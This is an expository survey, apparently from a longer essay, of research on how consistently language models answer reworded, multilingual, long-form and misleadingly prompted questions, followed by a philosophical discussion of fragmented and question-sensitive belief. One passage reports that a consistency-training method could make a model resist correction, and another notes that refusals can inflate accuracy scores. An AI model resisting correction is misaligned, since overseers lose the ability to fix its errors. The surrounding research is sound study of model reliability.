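Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, drew attention to how easily paraphrasing a query changed the answers of an earlier generation of models. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs* (2021) used consistency across paraphrases as a measure of belief, and also tested whether models accepted what a fact entails. Whether an inconsistent model can still have a belief depends on one's theory of belief, but researchers can measure consistency without settling that question.

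Larger models are still inconsistent. Campese and Lauriola, in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, tested 11 open models with between 3.8 and 235 billion weights. They took 1,000 factual questions and had other models write rewordings of each in six languages. Their score uses a further model that turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning:

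coherence = average similarity between the vectors of two answers, over all pairs of rewordings

The models' coherence scores across all languages ranged from 38.6 to 51.6, on a scale where identical answers score 100. More accurate models tended to be more coherent, with a correlation of 0.64 in English and 0.39 across all six languages. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3, whose version with 235 billion weights was more accurate than the one with 80 billion (41.3% compared with 35.1%) but less coherent (46.1 compared with 49.1).

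These scores only roughly measure whether the answers agree. Two sentences that name different clubs can have similar vectors, while "the Boardwalk" and a paragraph about the Boardwalk may not. The rewordings also add some error. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 5% differed in meaning from the original question. At that rate, about 10% of pairs would contain at least one faulty rewording.

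Campese and Lauriola therefore also counted how many of nine rewordings of each question the Qwen3 models answered correctly. For many questions, the models got some right but not all nine. The researchers argue that a model that can answer one rewording has the knowledge to answer them all. This rule is lenient, like the one Calderon and colleagues use for encoding, and a lucky guess would satisfy it.

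A model's accuracy can depend much more on the language of a question than on its wording. *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports results on maths problems in 11 languages. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 92.8% of them in English and 4.0% in Swahili, while a version with 72 billion weights solved 94.4% in English and 57.2% in Swahili. The smaller model can evidently do the maths, so it probably fails in Swahili because it doesn't understand the questions. A model that fails to give a fact in a language it handles badly could also be misunderstanding the question, and asking it to translate the question first would be a simple check.

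### Short and long questions

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš tested whether models that can answer a question on its own also answer it correctly when it is part of a longer request. Their benchmark, SLAQ, covers 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them widely read and half obscure. For each article, an OpenAI model wrote five short questions and one long question that asks for all five facts, and the researchers checked the questions by hand.

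Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion weights answered all 3,000 short questions and 600 long ones, and a Gemini model marked the answers. The study uses two main scores:

alignment = facts with the same result both times / all facts

signed alignment = (facts right both times − facts wrong both times) / all facts

Nearly every model had an alignment of 73 to 78%. Signed alignment varied more, from −0.01 to −0.51, and was negative for every model because each got more facts wrong both times than right both times. A model with an alignment of 75% and a signed alignment of −0.01 gets 37% of the facts right both times and 38% wrong both times. With a signed alignment of −0.51, it gets 12% right both times and 63% wrong both times. Two different wrong answers also count as aligned, so a model can score high without repeating the same answer.

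The models got the remaining quarter or so of the facts right in one format and wrong in the other, usually right when the question stood alone and wrong in the long answer. They had enough information to answer correctly at least once, although some of those answers may have been guesses.

Accuracy in the long answers fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. According to ul Islam and colleagues, handling several requests at once makes recall progressively worse. The later questions could also have been harder, because a model wrote them in order while reading the article and may have started with the best-known facts. Comparing accuracy at each position with accuracy on the same questions asked alone would separate the two explanations.

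The researchers also found that models were more likely to answer correctly after a run of right answers. After four in a row, a model had a 57% chance of getting the fifth right, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three wrong answers in a row, its chance of getting the next one right fell from 45% to 24%. They conclude that successes and errors reinforce themselves. But four right answers are also a sign that the article is about something the model knows well, especially in a benchmark that mixes famous and obscure topics. To show that one error causes another, researchers would have to change an earlier answer and see whether the later ones change too.

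To look for a cause inside the models, ul Islam and colleagues switched off one component at a time in four small ones and recorded which mattered for each answer. The two answers about a fact relied on slightly more similar components when the model got both right than when it got only one right (an overlap of 0.316 compared with 0.272). Similarities of this kind correctly predicted whether the two results would match for about three quarters of 240 facts, compared with half for guessing. The experiment doesn't establish whether using different components causes the wrong answers or only accompanies them.

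### Giving an answer and judging it

A model may reject a statement that its own answer implies. In *Illusions of Confidence*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked a model which single from AIR's album *Moon Safari* was on the soundtrack of a 1999 film. The model named "Sexy Boy" in 87% of attempts, but answered "No" when they asked whether the song was on the album.

Some apparent contradictions are less clear. In another of the study's cases, a model always named Queen Emma as a co-founder of the Queen's Medical Center, but said no when the researchers asked whether "Emma" is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii. Without her title, the name could refer to many people, so the two answers may not conflict.

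Questions with several right answers can test a model's consistency separately from its accuracy. The number sequence 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8, if each number is double the last, or with 7, if the steps grow by one. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) tested OpenAI's models by having them continue such sequences and, in a separate prompt, state the rule behind them. A model is consistent if the rule it states produces the number it chose. More capable models were more consistent, but models were poor at judging their own consistency. Even models that usually kept to one rule assigned substantial probability to other valid answers.

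Gekhman and colleagues found that a model's verdicts on proposed answers ranked them better than its probabilities of writing them did, so judging is not always harder than answering. However, a model can favour "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Villuri and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B accepted every conclusion. Asking both whether an answer is right and whether it is wrong would expose such a bias, because a model that always answers "yes" would contradict itself.

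### Logical checks when nobody knows the answer

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed a general method for finding errors without an answer key. They ask a model questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then check whether the model's answers fit that relation. For example, a team must survive the group stage to win the World Cup. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning but a lower chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

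Fluri and colleagues first checked for consistency in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of 200,000 positions, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Letting the program search eight times as many moves before each evaluation reduced such failures only three- to sevenfold. The researchers found up to nine times as many failures when they looked for them deliberately as when they sampled positions at random, so a low failure rate on random questions can understate how many errors a determined tester would find.

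The language models tested were much less consistent. GPT-4 sometimes forecast a worse sporting record for a later year than for an earlier one, though records can't get worse. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes became more likely to grant a suspect bail when the researchers added a crime to the suspect's record. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models forecast, but the same checks can be used on any model.

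The probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation should also sum to 1. Suppose a model gives a 0.7 probability that it will rain tomorrow and a 0.5 probability that it will not, which sum to 1.2. A bookmaker uses these probabilities as prices for tickets that pay £1 if the stated outcome happens, and will buy or sell at those prices. A customer sells him a ticket on rain for 70p and a ticket on no rain for 50p. The customer receives £1.20 and has to pay out exactly £1, whatever the weather, so the bookmaker is certain to lose 20p. (Real bookmakers also quote prices that sum to more than £1, but they only sell at those prices, so the excess is their profit.) If the prices summed to less than £1, the customer could profit by buying both tickets instead.

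The size of the violation also limits how accurate the forecasts can be. If the true probability of rain were 0.6, both forecasts would be wrong by 0.1. For any other true probability, at least one would be wrong by more. Forecasts that pass the check can still be very inaccurate. For example, a model that gives a 0.9 probability of rain and a 0.1 probability of no rain would pass even if the forecast were for a desert, where rain is rare.

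### Facts that change under interference

A model that answers a question correctly every time can still be easily led to a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues found 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added text to the prompt showing several other AI systems giving the same wrong answer, accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%.

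The study describes facts as collapsing under mild interference, but a unanimous false answer is quite strong. It is also unclear how typical this drop is. In a later test, the same model was given six wrong answers from other systems, and its accuracy was 81% on one group of facts and 62% on another.

The two groups come from a score that Xu and colleagues call neighbour-consistency belief. It measures whether a model that knows a fact also knows related facts:

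score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the corresponding shares for m related questions. Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly and gets three related questions right in 90%, 80% and 20% of attempts. Its score is 1 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2)^(1/3) = 0.52. If it always got one of the related questions wrong, its score would be 0, however well it did on the others.

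The researchers wrote roughly eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts. Among the facts that a model had always answered correctly, they compared the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. The table shows the percentage drop in accuracy when the prompt included one misleading contribution from another AI system.

| Model | High-scoring facts | Low-scoring facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
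| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

The low-scoring facts were more fragile in every model. Repeating the main question could not have revealed this, because the models had answered it correctly every time for both groups. But knowing the related facts may not be what protected the high-scoring facts, which were also much better known, with a median popularity of about 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for the low-scoring ones. A model may retain a famous fact because its training text repeated it often. Comparing facts of equal popularity would show whether the related questions help predict which facts are fragile.

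Prompting the models to reason before they answered did not reliably help. It increased the drop for Qwen2.5-32B's low-scoring facts from 25.7% to 31.6%, while asking the model to reconsider its answer in a second turn reduced the drop to 23.0%. A change of answer is not always a fault, since an unsure model might reasonably defer to others who agree with each other.

### Adding invented and fictional statements

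The interfering text can also be unrelated to the question. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models with a method they call P-StaT. They asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither, then asked again after adding 100 other statements to the prompt. These were either about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates, or about well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, SpongeBob SquarePants's underwater home.

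After reading the invented statements, the models stopped accepting 36.3% of all the true statements tested about cities. They had accepted only 61% of these statements beforehand, so they gave up 59% of the ones they had accepted. They also gave up 66% of the true statements they had accepted about medical treatments and 53% of those about word meanings. Fiction had a smaller effect, with the models giving up 43% for cities, 60% for medical treatments and 45% for word meanings.

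Much of this effect may come from putting 100 statements of any kind before the question. The experiment did not include a prompt with 100 ordinary true statements, which would measure that. The fictional statements are a partial control, and the comparison with them suggests that unfamiliar names add 6 to 17 percentage points to the effect.

Dies and colleagues also applied a version of the test to the models' activations. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then retrained it with the invented statements labelled as true. Of all the true statements tested about word meanings, 32.7% were accepted by the original probe but rejected by the retrained one, compared with only 2.1% of those about cities. Retraining the probe with random numbers labelled as true had nearly as large an effect for cities, at 1.8%.

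They describe both results as the retraction of beliefs. But the second test changed only the probe and left the model's weights and activations the same, so it does not show a model giving up a belief. It does suggest that activations for true and invented definitions are hard to tell apart, which may help explain why the models are unstable.

### Consistency as a text grows

A model's answers can also shift during long thinking or a long conversation, even if nobody interferes. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters et al., 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs are the same before and after the text grows. It used multiple-choice questions designed so that any option is correct, so that a model wouldn't seem inconsistent only because it couldn't solve the problem.

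Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Further training on code and mathematical text improved consistency, but the models trained this way also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and superficially consistent answers do not necessarily go together.

In conversations, the timing of a change may also matter. *Firm or Fickle* (Li, 2025) proposed a score that gives more weight to stability in the early turns and accounts for whether a model recovers after changing its answer. A simple count of changes would not distinguish a model that changes its answer and then recovers from one that changes its answer twice and ends up wrong.

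### Controls for misleading scores

When the truth is known, consistently wrong answers are the easiest problem to control for. Researchers can report accuracy next to consistency, or use a score like signed alignment that separates facts a model gets right every time from those it gets wrong every time. For forecasts, they have to wait until at least some of the outcomes are known.

A model can also score well by refusing to answer, since repeated refusals never contradict each other. Xu and colleagues therefore report coverage, the share of attempts in which a model gives an answer. They calculate accuracy only from those attempts. If a model answers 10 times out of 30 and is right 9 times, its accuracy is 90% but its coverage is only 33%. The thinking version of Qwen3 refused more often on the low-scoring facts, which may partly explain why its accuracy held up better than the other models'.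 Similarly, a forecasting model that gives every event a probability of 0.5 always passes the check on an event and its negation, although its forecasts are useless.

Random variation can look like a conflict between wordings. Suppose a model names the Boardwalk with probability 0.7 and the Haçienda with probability 0.3, however someone asks. Two answers will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, even though the wording makes no difference. The control is to repeat each wording several times:

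effect of wording = disagreement between different wordings − disagreement between repeats of one wording

In this example, the result is 42 − 42 = 0. Setting the temperature to 0 also removes the randomness, but it can exaggerate small differences. If a rewording lowers the Boardwalk's probability from 0.51 to 0.49, and the Haçienda has the rest, the model's answer switches from the Boardwalk to the Haçienda. Fluri and colleagues note that averaging several answers makes a model more consistent. They add that nobody should trust a model with important decisions if randomness alone often makes it contradict itself.

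### Training for consistency

The simplest way to benefit from consistency, which requires no training, is to ask a model the same question in several ways and take the most common answer. In *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, combining answers to rewordings raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 90.0% to 94.1% on one set of maths problems and from 75.2% to 77.4% on another. Combining its answers in 11 languages gave 93.6%, slightly better than English alone, even though the model failed almost completely in some of the languages. This works because wrong answers to a maths problem tend to differ from one another, so it doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time.

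Making probabilities consistent can guarantee a small gain in accuracy. Suppose someone corrects forecasts of 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain to 0.6 and 0.4. A common score for forecasts is the sum of their squared errors, where lower is better. If it rains, the correction lowers the score from 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 to 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If it stays dry, the score falls from 0.74 to 0.72. The score improves by 0.02 either way, but the corrected forecasts could still be far from the true probability.

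Training a model to be consistent has mostly improved its stability. Li reports that accounting for the model's confidence during generation makes answers more stable without reducing accuracy. *From Drift to Coherence* reports a similar result for methods that stop a model's probabilities from drifting when it produces repeated answers. Neither result means the models learned more facts.

Xu and colleagues measured both effects. They took 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B did not know and first trained it on many rewordings of each question and answer. They then trained a copy to give the same answer probabilities with extra text in front of the question as the original gave without it. The extra text was either related to the fact or general background. On plain questions, accuracy hardly changed, at 93.0% compared with 92.4%. With misleading text in the prompt, it rose from 30.9% to 60.6%. (The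 copy also had more training in total, which may account for some of the gain.)

The second stage therefore protected facts the model had already learned. It would also protect a false answer, because the copy learns to match the original whether or not the original is right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method could make a model resist correction.

Deductive closure training is meant to make a model's statements logically consistent. The model writes statements that follow from a starting statement or contradict it, and estimates how likely each one is to be true. A program selects the most probable set of statements that do not contradict each other, and developers fine-tune the model on that set. This can correct a false statement if the model is more confident of the statements that conflict with it. But if several false statements support each other, the program may keep them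 all and discard a true statement that contradicts them.

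## Belief that is divided or available only in some conditions

People also contradict themselves and fail to see what follows from their beliefs. The standard philosophical model of belief allows for neither. Some philosophers have tried to fix the model with fragmentation, the view that a person has several separate belief states, each guiding them in different circumstances.

### The possible-worlds model

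The standard model of belief goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the foundational text in epistemic logic according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*. The model uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each of a person's beliefs rules out some worlds, and the person believes whatever is true in all the worlds that remain.

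Suppose a football fan is considering whether it is raining in Milan and whether AC Milan's match is off. There are four kinds of world, since it may be wet or dry and the match may be on or off. If she believes that it is raining, she rules out the two dry kinds. If she also believes that rain means no match, she rules out the worlds with both rain and a match. In the only kind left, it is raining and the match is off, so she can't hold these two beliefs without also believing that the match is off.

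The model makes three demands on every believer:

- Anyone who believes P also believes everything that P entails, because every world in which P is true is one in which those consequences are true.
- Anyone who believes P and believes Q also believes "P and Q", because both are true in all the remaining worlds.
- Nobody has inconsistent beliefs, because at least one world remains and all the person's beliefs are true in it.

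Together, the first two demands mean that a person believes everything that follows logically from their beliefs. Philosophers call such a believer logically omniscient. The result is especially strange in mathematics. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, including all those a person has not ruled out, so the model implies that everyone believes it. For example, every schoolchild in 1950 would have believed Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved only in the 1990s.

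Some philosophers keep the model because it fits their view of what a belief is. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, describe Robert Stalnaker's view that to believe something is roughly to be in a state that, under ideal conditions, one would be in only if it were true. Similarly, a thermometer reading that shows the room is above 20 degrees also shows that it is above 10. A state that carries information in this way also carries whatever that information entails, so philosophers who hold this view need another explanation of why people seem to miss consequences of what they believe.

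### Lewis's street and railway

David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), used himself as an example. He once believed three things about Princeton, where he taught:

- Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
- The railway nearby runs roughly north–south.
- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

These beliefs cannot all be true. In classical logic, inconsistent statements entail every statement, so if Lewis had believed everything that followed from his beliefs, he would have believed every statement. Some logicians avoid this result by weakening the rules of logic. Lewis kept the rules and proposed instead that his beliefs had been divided into two overlapping fragments, which were active in different situations.

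Andy Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), imagines how someone with these beliefs might behave. On Nassau Street, Lewis points across the street when someone asks him which way is north. On the train, he points along the tracks. In both places he says that the street and the railway are parallel, and he walks at right angles to one to reach the other. Two coherent pictures of the town would explain this:

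| | Fragment that guides him on the street | Fragment that guides him on the train |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nassau Street | East–west | North–south |
| The railway | East–west | North–south |
| Parallel? | Yes | Yes |

Lewis counts a person as believing whatever is true according to at least one fragment. He therefore believed that the street ran east–west and that the railway ran north–south, but he did not believe both together, because no fragment contained both. On this view, people need not believe the conjunction of their beliefs, though they must still believe whatever follows from any single belief. Consistency is required only within each fragment. When Lewis considered the fragments together, he concluded instead that both ran northeast–southwest.

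Lewis also mentions a stricter rule, which counts something as believed only if it is true according to every fragment. By that rule, he would have believed that the street and the railway were parallel but had no belief about the direction of either, even though he would have confidently pointed north in both places.

Egan objects that giving Lewis a single, inconsistent set of beliefs, though it might seem simpler, would not predict what he does. Someone who always thought that Princeton had an impossible layout would presumably be baffled wherever they went, though it is hard to say how they would act. Lewis behaves sensibly both on the street and on the train, but he uses a different mental map in each place. He need not keep changing his mind to do this, because, as Stalnaker stressed, a person can be in two stable belief states at the same time, each of which shows in different situations.

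Fragments can also explain missed inferences. Egan tells of a friend whose television went dark when a storm cut the power to the house. The friend decided to check email instead and went upstairs to turn on the computer, despite knowing that it needed electricity. People who make such a mistake are naturally embarrassed rather than surprised. On the fragmented account, learning of the power cut changed the beliefs that guided the friend's use of the television, but not those that guided their use of the computer.

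### Access tables

Predicting behaviour from a list of fragments requires knowing when each one is in use. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, therefore pair each body of information with its "elicitation conditions", the circumstances in which a person can use it.

They introduce the idea with the reverse phone book, which lists the same names and numbers as an ordinary phone book but sorts them by number. Computer hackers in the early 1980s prized these books because a hacker who wanted to trick someone at a certain number could look up the person's name and use it on the phone to gain their trust. Finding the name in an ordinary phone book would have meant reading through hundreds of pages.

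Human memory can be just as lopsided. In Elga and Rayo's main example, Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, whom he rarely sees. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in apartment 23-H. But if someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he groans, scratches his head and can't answer. His access table looks like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information accessible in that condition |
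| --- | --- |
| Someone gives Jack a name and asks for the apartment | The person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives Jack an apartment and asks for the name | No relevant information |

A full table would have many more rows. Together with Jack's desires, it predicts what he will do. If he wants to deliver a misaddressed letter to Beatrice Ogden, he will take it to the right door, but he won't be able to call out her name when he gets there. (The information in a table may be false, and a person need not have stored it in advance, as long as he or she can produce it at once.)

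Now suppose Jack takes a test with two questions:

1. Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment ___.
2. The neighbour who lives in 23-H is called ___.

The same fact completes both sentences, so Jack should get both right if he believes it and both wrong if he doesn't. But he can complete only the first. Degrees of belief don't explain this either, because if he were half-confident, he would hesitate over both.

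One might reply that Jack forms a belief about 23-H only when someone mentions Beatrice Ogden. Elga and Rayo ask what in his earlier state of mind lets him answer so quickly. If nothing does, his memories are not part of his state of mind, which is hard to accept. If he has a memory that becomes a belief when he recalls it, a full account must still specify which questions make him recall it, and the access table contains that information.

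A person's access to information can change without the person learning anything new. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in the letters "mt". Most readers have to think, although they already know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. Solving the puzzle makes that knowledge available for answering a new question.

In other cases, a person acts on different information for different purposes. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who always picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but who helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. To distinguish her from a second witness who picks fat, beardless men and describes a thin, bearded one to the artist, we have to say which information each uses for which task. Calling her confused, or saying that she believes both descriptions, would be equally true of the second witness. The same applies to skills. To turn right,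 a cyclist typically starts by steering left. Competent cyclists do this without thinking, but if they had to explain it, most would say that they start by steering right.

Elga and Rayo do not accept Lewis's rule that a person believes whatever is true in one fragment. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, that someone believes something if their access table predicts enough of the behaviour people ordinarily associate with that belief. By this test, Jack may count as believing that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, but there may be no simple answer to what the witness believes.

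### Whether fragments explain anything

Aaron Norby, in *Against fragmentation* (2014), argues that appealing to fragments of belief only restates what the fragments are supposed to explain. Defenders of fragments say that a person acts on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But Norby thinks that calling a fragment active means only that it is guiding what the person does, so the explanation amounts to saying that people act on a belief when they act on it.

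The principle still fails if it is weakened to say that people act on their beliefs in some circumstances, because people also act in some circumstances on things they don't believe. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold, but in that conversation you act as if it were, going along with the description to keep things moving.

Norby also doubts that fragments match anything in the mind. Whether people recall a fact depends on how recently and how often they have recalled it, and on the cues around them. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it after seeing the letters "Sal". Such cues can bring back one memory but not another, even when both belong to the same memory system. Fragments would therefore not match the divisions that psychologists have found. By contrast, Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue in *The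 Fragmentation of Belief* (2021) that cognitive science gives strong evidence that people store beliefs in fragments.

Elga and Rayo intend an access table to describe what information a person can use and when, whatever mechanism is responsible, so fragments don't have to be parts of the mind. Such a table is informative if it reveals a pattern. For example, someone who has seen the witness at two line-ups can predict what she will do at a third, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong.

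This reply works only if the conditions are broad enough. If every question had its own row, the table would list everything the person had ever done and predict nothing. Elga and Rayo therefore want the conditions to be fine enough to account for as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to leave a reasonably systematic description. They don't say how to balance these two aims, and Egan calls the choice an open and urgent question. Dividing conditions by time or place alone is not enough, because the same person can use different information for different tasks at the same moment. Egan adapts an example from Stalnaker in which a man plays excellent chess while giving his classmates terrible advice about their games.

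Norby's objection is therefore strongest against anyone who adds a fragment after each mistake, and weaker against a table filled in beforehand and then tested on new cases. But such a table only records the pattern, such as that Jack can recall the apartment from the name but not the name from the apartment. Psychologists would still have to explain why.

### Contradictory answers to the same question

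Fragmentation may also allow too much inconsistency. In Lewis's example, the street ran east–west according to the fragment he used when he was on it, and north–south according to the fragment he used on the train. By his own rule, he believed both. Fragmentation stops him from believing the contradiction "it runs east–west and north–south", but he can still give opposite answers when asked which way the street runs, and the theory doesn't limit how often this can happen.

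In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (2023), Daniel Hoek treats beliefs as answers to questions. On his account, even a minimally rational person avoids blatant inconsistency (contradicting themselves on a single question), but may still have beliefs that conflict in less obvious ways.

Defenders of fragments can reply that people do contradict themselves like this, as the witness does, and that a theory of belief has to be able to describe them whether or not they are rational. Egan argues that being fragmented can even be the more rational option. Suppose a person's evidence supports a claim, but an unreliable habit of mind pushes them to deny it. Being divided, and so denying the claim only in some circumstances, is better than denying it in all of them. Keeping a doubtful belief in one fragment also stops it from affecting everything else the person thinks and does.

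This answers the objection to fragmentation as a description of people. To defend fragmentation as an account of minimal rationality, its supporters would also need a rule for which conflicts between fragments are acceptable.

### Mathematical ignorance

Ignorance of mathematics is harder to explain, because a mathematical truth holds in every possible world and is therefore part of every fragment. Stalnaker answers that people who seem not to know a theorem are ignorant about language, because they don't know that a certain sentence expresses a truth. The sentence could have meant something else, so it expresses a truth in some worlds and not in others, and a person can fail to know that it does.

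Stalnaker saw that this was not enough. A student may know that each axiom of a logical system expresses a truth and that the system's rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. It follows that every theorem expresses a truth, so the student should know this of each theorem too. Stalnaker therefore added fragmentation. The student's knowledge of the axioms and rules may be split among several fragments, none of which entails all the theorems.

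Bjerring and Tang argue that the problem returns inside a single fragment. If a fragment contains even two premises and a few rules, it also contains every conclusion that follows from them, however long the derivation. They call this local omniscience. For example, someone doing long multiplication can have the two numbers, the multiplication table and the method in mind and still need a minute or so to find the answer, but a fragment that contained all of these would already contain the answer.

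A defender could say that nobody has all of this in mind at once, because each step uses only a couple of digits and one line of the table. Bjerring and Tang think that dividing the mind so finely is psychologically unrealistic and leaves too little rationality. If two premises and a rule can be in different fragments, the theory no longer predicts that someone who accepts "Rome is hot" and "If Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" will accept that there are many fountains in Rome.

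Another reply is that a person may know a rule in general but not recognise a particular case of it, as certainly happens in difficult proofs. Bjerring and Tang answer that this happens because people don't fully grasp the form of a complicated sentence, whereas their argument concerns someone who understands every premise.

Elga and Rayo developed a third reply in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2022). They hold that rationality requires people to be logically competent but not logically omniscient. On their account, a fragment has to respect only the obvious connections between sentences the person is attending to. Someone can attend to "it is windy and rainy" as a whole without attending to "it is rainy", much as they can attend to a forest without attending to each tree.

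Bjerring and Tang respond with conclusions whose parts all have the person's attention already. From A and B, one can infer "A and B", then "B, and A and B", and so on. Each step is obvious and introduces nothing new, so it is unclear why the person's attention should stop at any particular point. A defender could say that people don't attend to a sentence until they have thought of it. That is plausible, but the explanation then depends on how people come to think of sentences, and dividing worlds into fragments doesn't explain that.

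### Retrieval instead of fragments

Wolfgang Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* (2026) starts from the problem of retrieving information. Schwarz describes making a chess move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two moves. A friend could explain the mistake by pointing out that the opponent can move a bishop to a certain square, that Schwarz then has only two replies, and that both lose. Schwarz already knew how bishops move and where the pieces were, so none of this would be news to him.

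Schwarz gives a similar example from arithmetic. He showed his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. For example, 57 is 5 × 10 + 7, or 5 × 9 + (5 + 7). Since 5 × 9 is divisible by 3, 57 is divisible by 3 if 5 + 7 is. According to Schwarz, his daughter already knew each fact in the explanation, and it only helped her put them together.

Fragmentation does not describe these cases well. As a 2004 discussion on Schwarz's blog pointed out, the rules of chess and the position on the board together entail which move is better. A weak player looking at the board uses both and can still miss that move, so a failure to bring them together cannot be the only explanation. Schwarz notes that people can typically combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, and that the fragmented models he knows do not account for this.

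Some philosophers instead add to the model impossible worlds where mathematical or logical falsehoods are true. A person who doesn't believe a theorem then doesn't rule out an impossible world where it is false. Schwarz finds this no more helpful, because when he thought his chess move was safe, he did not have in mind some impossible situation in which the bishop couldn't move or the checkmate didn't count.

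He suggests that people store a great deal of information in many formats, and that an action requires some of it in a particular format. They can fail to perform the action because the information is too hard to convert or because they can't easily find it. This account covers Jack's memory and the phone book, where no information needs to be combined, and the chess game, where a lot does. It also explains why a calculation takes time.

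Schwarz presents this as a direction for research, not a finished theory. Such a model would have to describe how people store and retrieve information in terms that don't depend on the details of the human brain, and he is not sure that one exists. There may be no simple, general description of when people fail to use what they know.

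## Belief as an answer to a specific question

Fragmentation explains contradictions and missed inferences by dividing a believer's beliefs into separate sets. Some philosophers instead tie each belief to the question it answers. Suppose Paul is going to Paris next week. On this view, believing this in answer to "Where is Paul going next week?" differs from believing it in answer to "When is Paul going to Paris?", though both beliefs are true in the same circumstances. Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek have developed the idea in different ways.

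### Questions as divisions of the possibilities

Both start from a standard way of representing questions, which sorts all possible worlds into groups, called cells, with one cell for each complete answer. "Is it raining?" has two cells, and "What month is it?" has 12. A partial answer, such as "June, July or August", leaves more than one cell open.

A question therefore shows which distinctions someone is drawing. The possible-worlds model assumes that believers draw every distinction. Yalcin dropped this assumption in *Belief as Question-Sensitive* (2018). On his account, a person's view on a question consists of the cells they have not ruled out. They believe a statement relative to that question if it is at least a partial answer and is true in all the remaining cells.

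Robert Stalnaker's example of King William III of England shows why it helps to treat belief as an answer to a specific question. William believed that he could avoid war with France. Avoiding war entails avoiding nuclear war, so the possible-worlds model implies that he also believed he could avoid nuclear war. This seems wrong, because he died in 1702, long before nuclear weapons existed. On Yalcin's account, William had a view on the question whose possible answers are war and no war, but not on the question whose possible answers are nuclear war, some other war and no war.

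In the lecture notes *Mind & Language*, Mandelkern (2026) explains that Yalcin still counts the absence of nuclear war as one of William's background beliefs. It is implicit in what William believes, but he can't use it until he draws the distinction. Yalcin compares deduction to raising the resolution of one's state of mind until the conclusion becomes visible.

Higher resolution has a cost. Yalcin measures it by the number of yes-or-no distinctions needed to tell a question's cells apart:

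cost in bits = log₂(number of cells), rounded up

Storing the answer to "What month is it?" takes 4 bits, and storing the answer to "What date is it?", which has 365 possible answers, takes 9. People with limited memories can't draw every distinction, so they miss some of what their beliefs entail.

### Hoek's puzzle about closure

In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek traces the trouble with the possible-worlds model to two assumptions. The first is that logically equivalent beliefs are identical, so anyone who holds one holds the other. The second is that anyone who believes a conjunction believes each of its parts. For example, someone who thinks tigers and zebras are striped surely thinks tigers are striped.

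Each assumption looks harmless, but together they imply that people believe everything that any of their beliefs entails. Suppose A entails B:

1. B is true whenever A is, so A is logically equivalent to "A and B".
2. Equivalent beliefs are identical, so anyone who believes A also believes "A and B".
3. Anyone who believes "A and B" believes B, so anyone who believes A believes B.

Let A be the claim that a box contains exactly 13 cartons of a dozen eggs each, and B the claim that the cartons contain 156 eggs in total. Joe may well believe A without having done the multiplication, but the proof implies that he already believes B.

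Avoiding this conclusion requires giving up one of the assumptions. As Hoek reads him, Yalcin gives up the one about conjunctions by allowing that a person can believe "A and B" in answer to a large question without believing A in answer to a smaller one. Hoek finds this hard to accept because no inference seems easier than inferring A from "A and B", so he gives up the assumption about equivalent beliefs instead.

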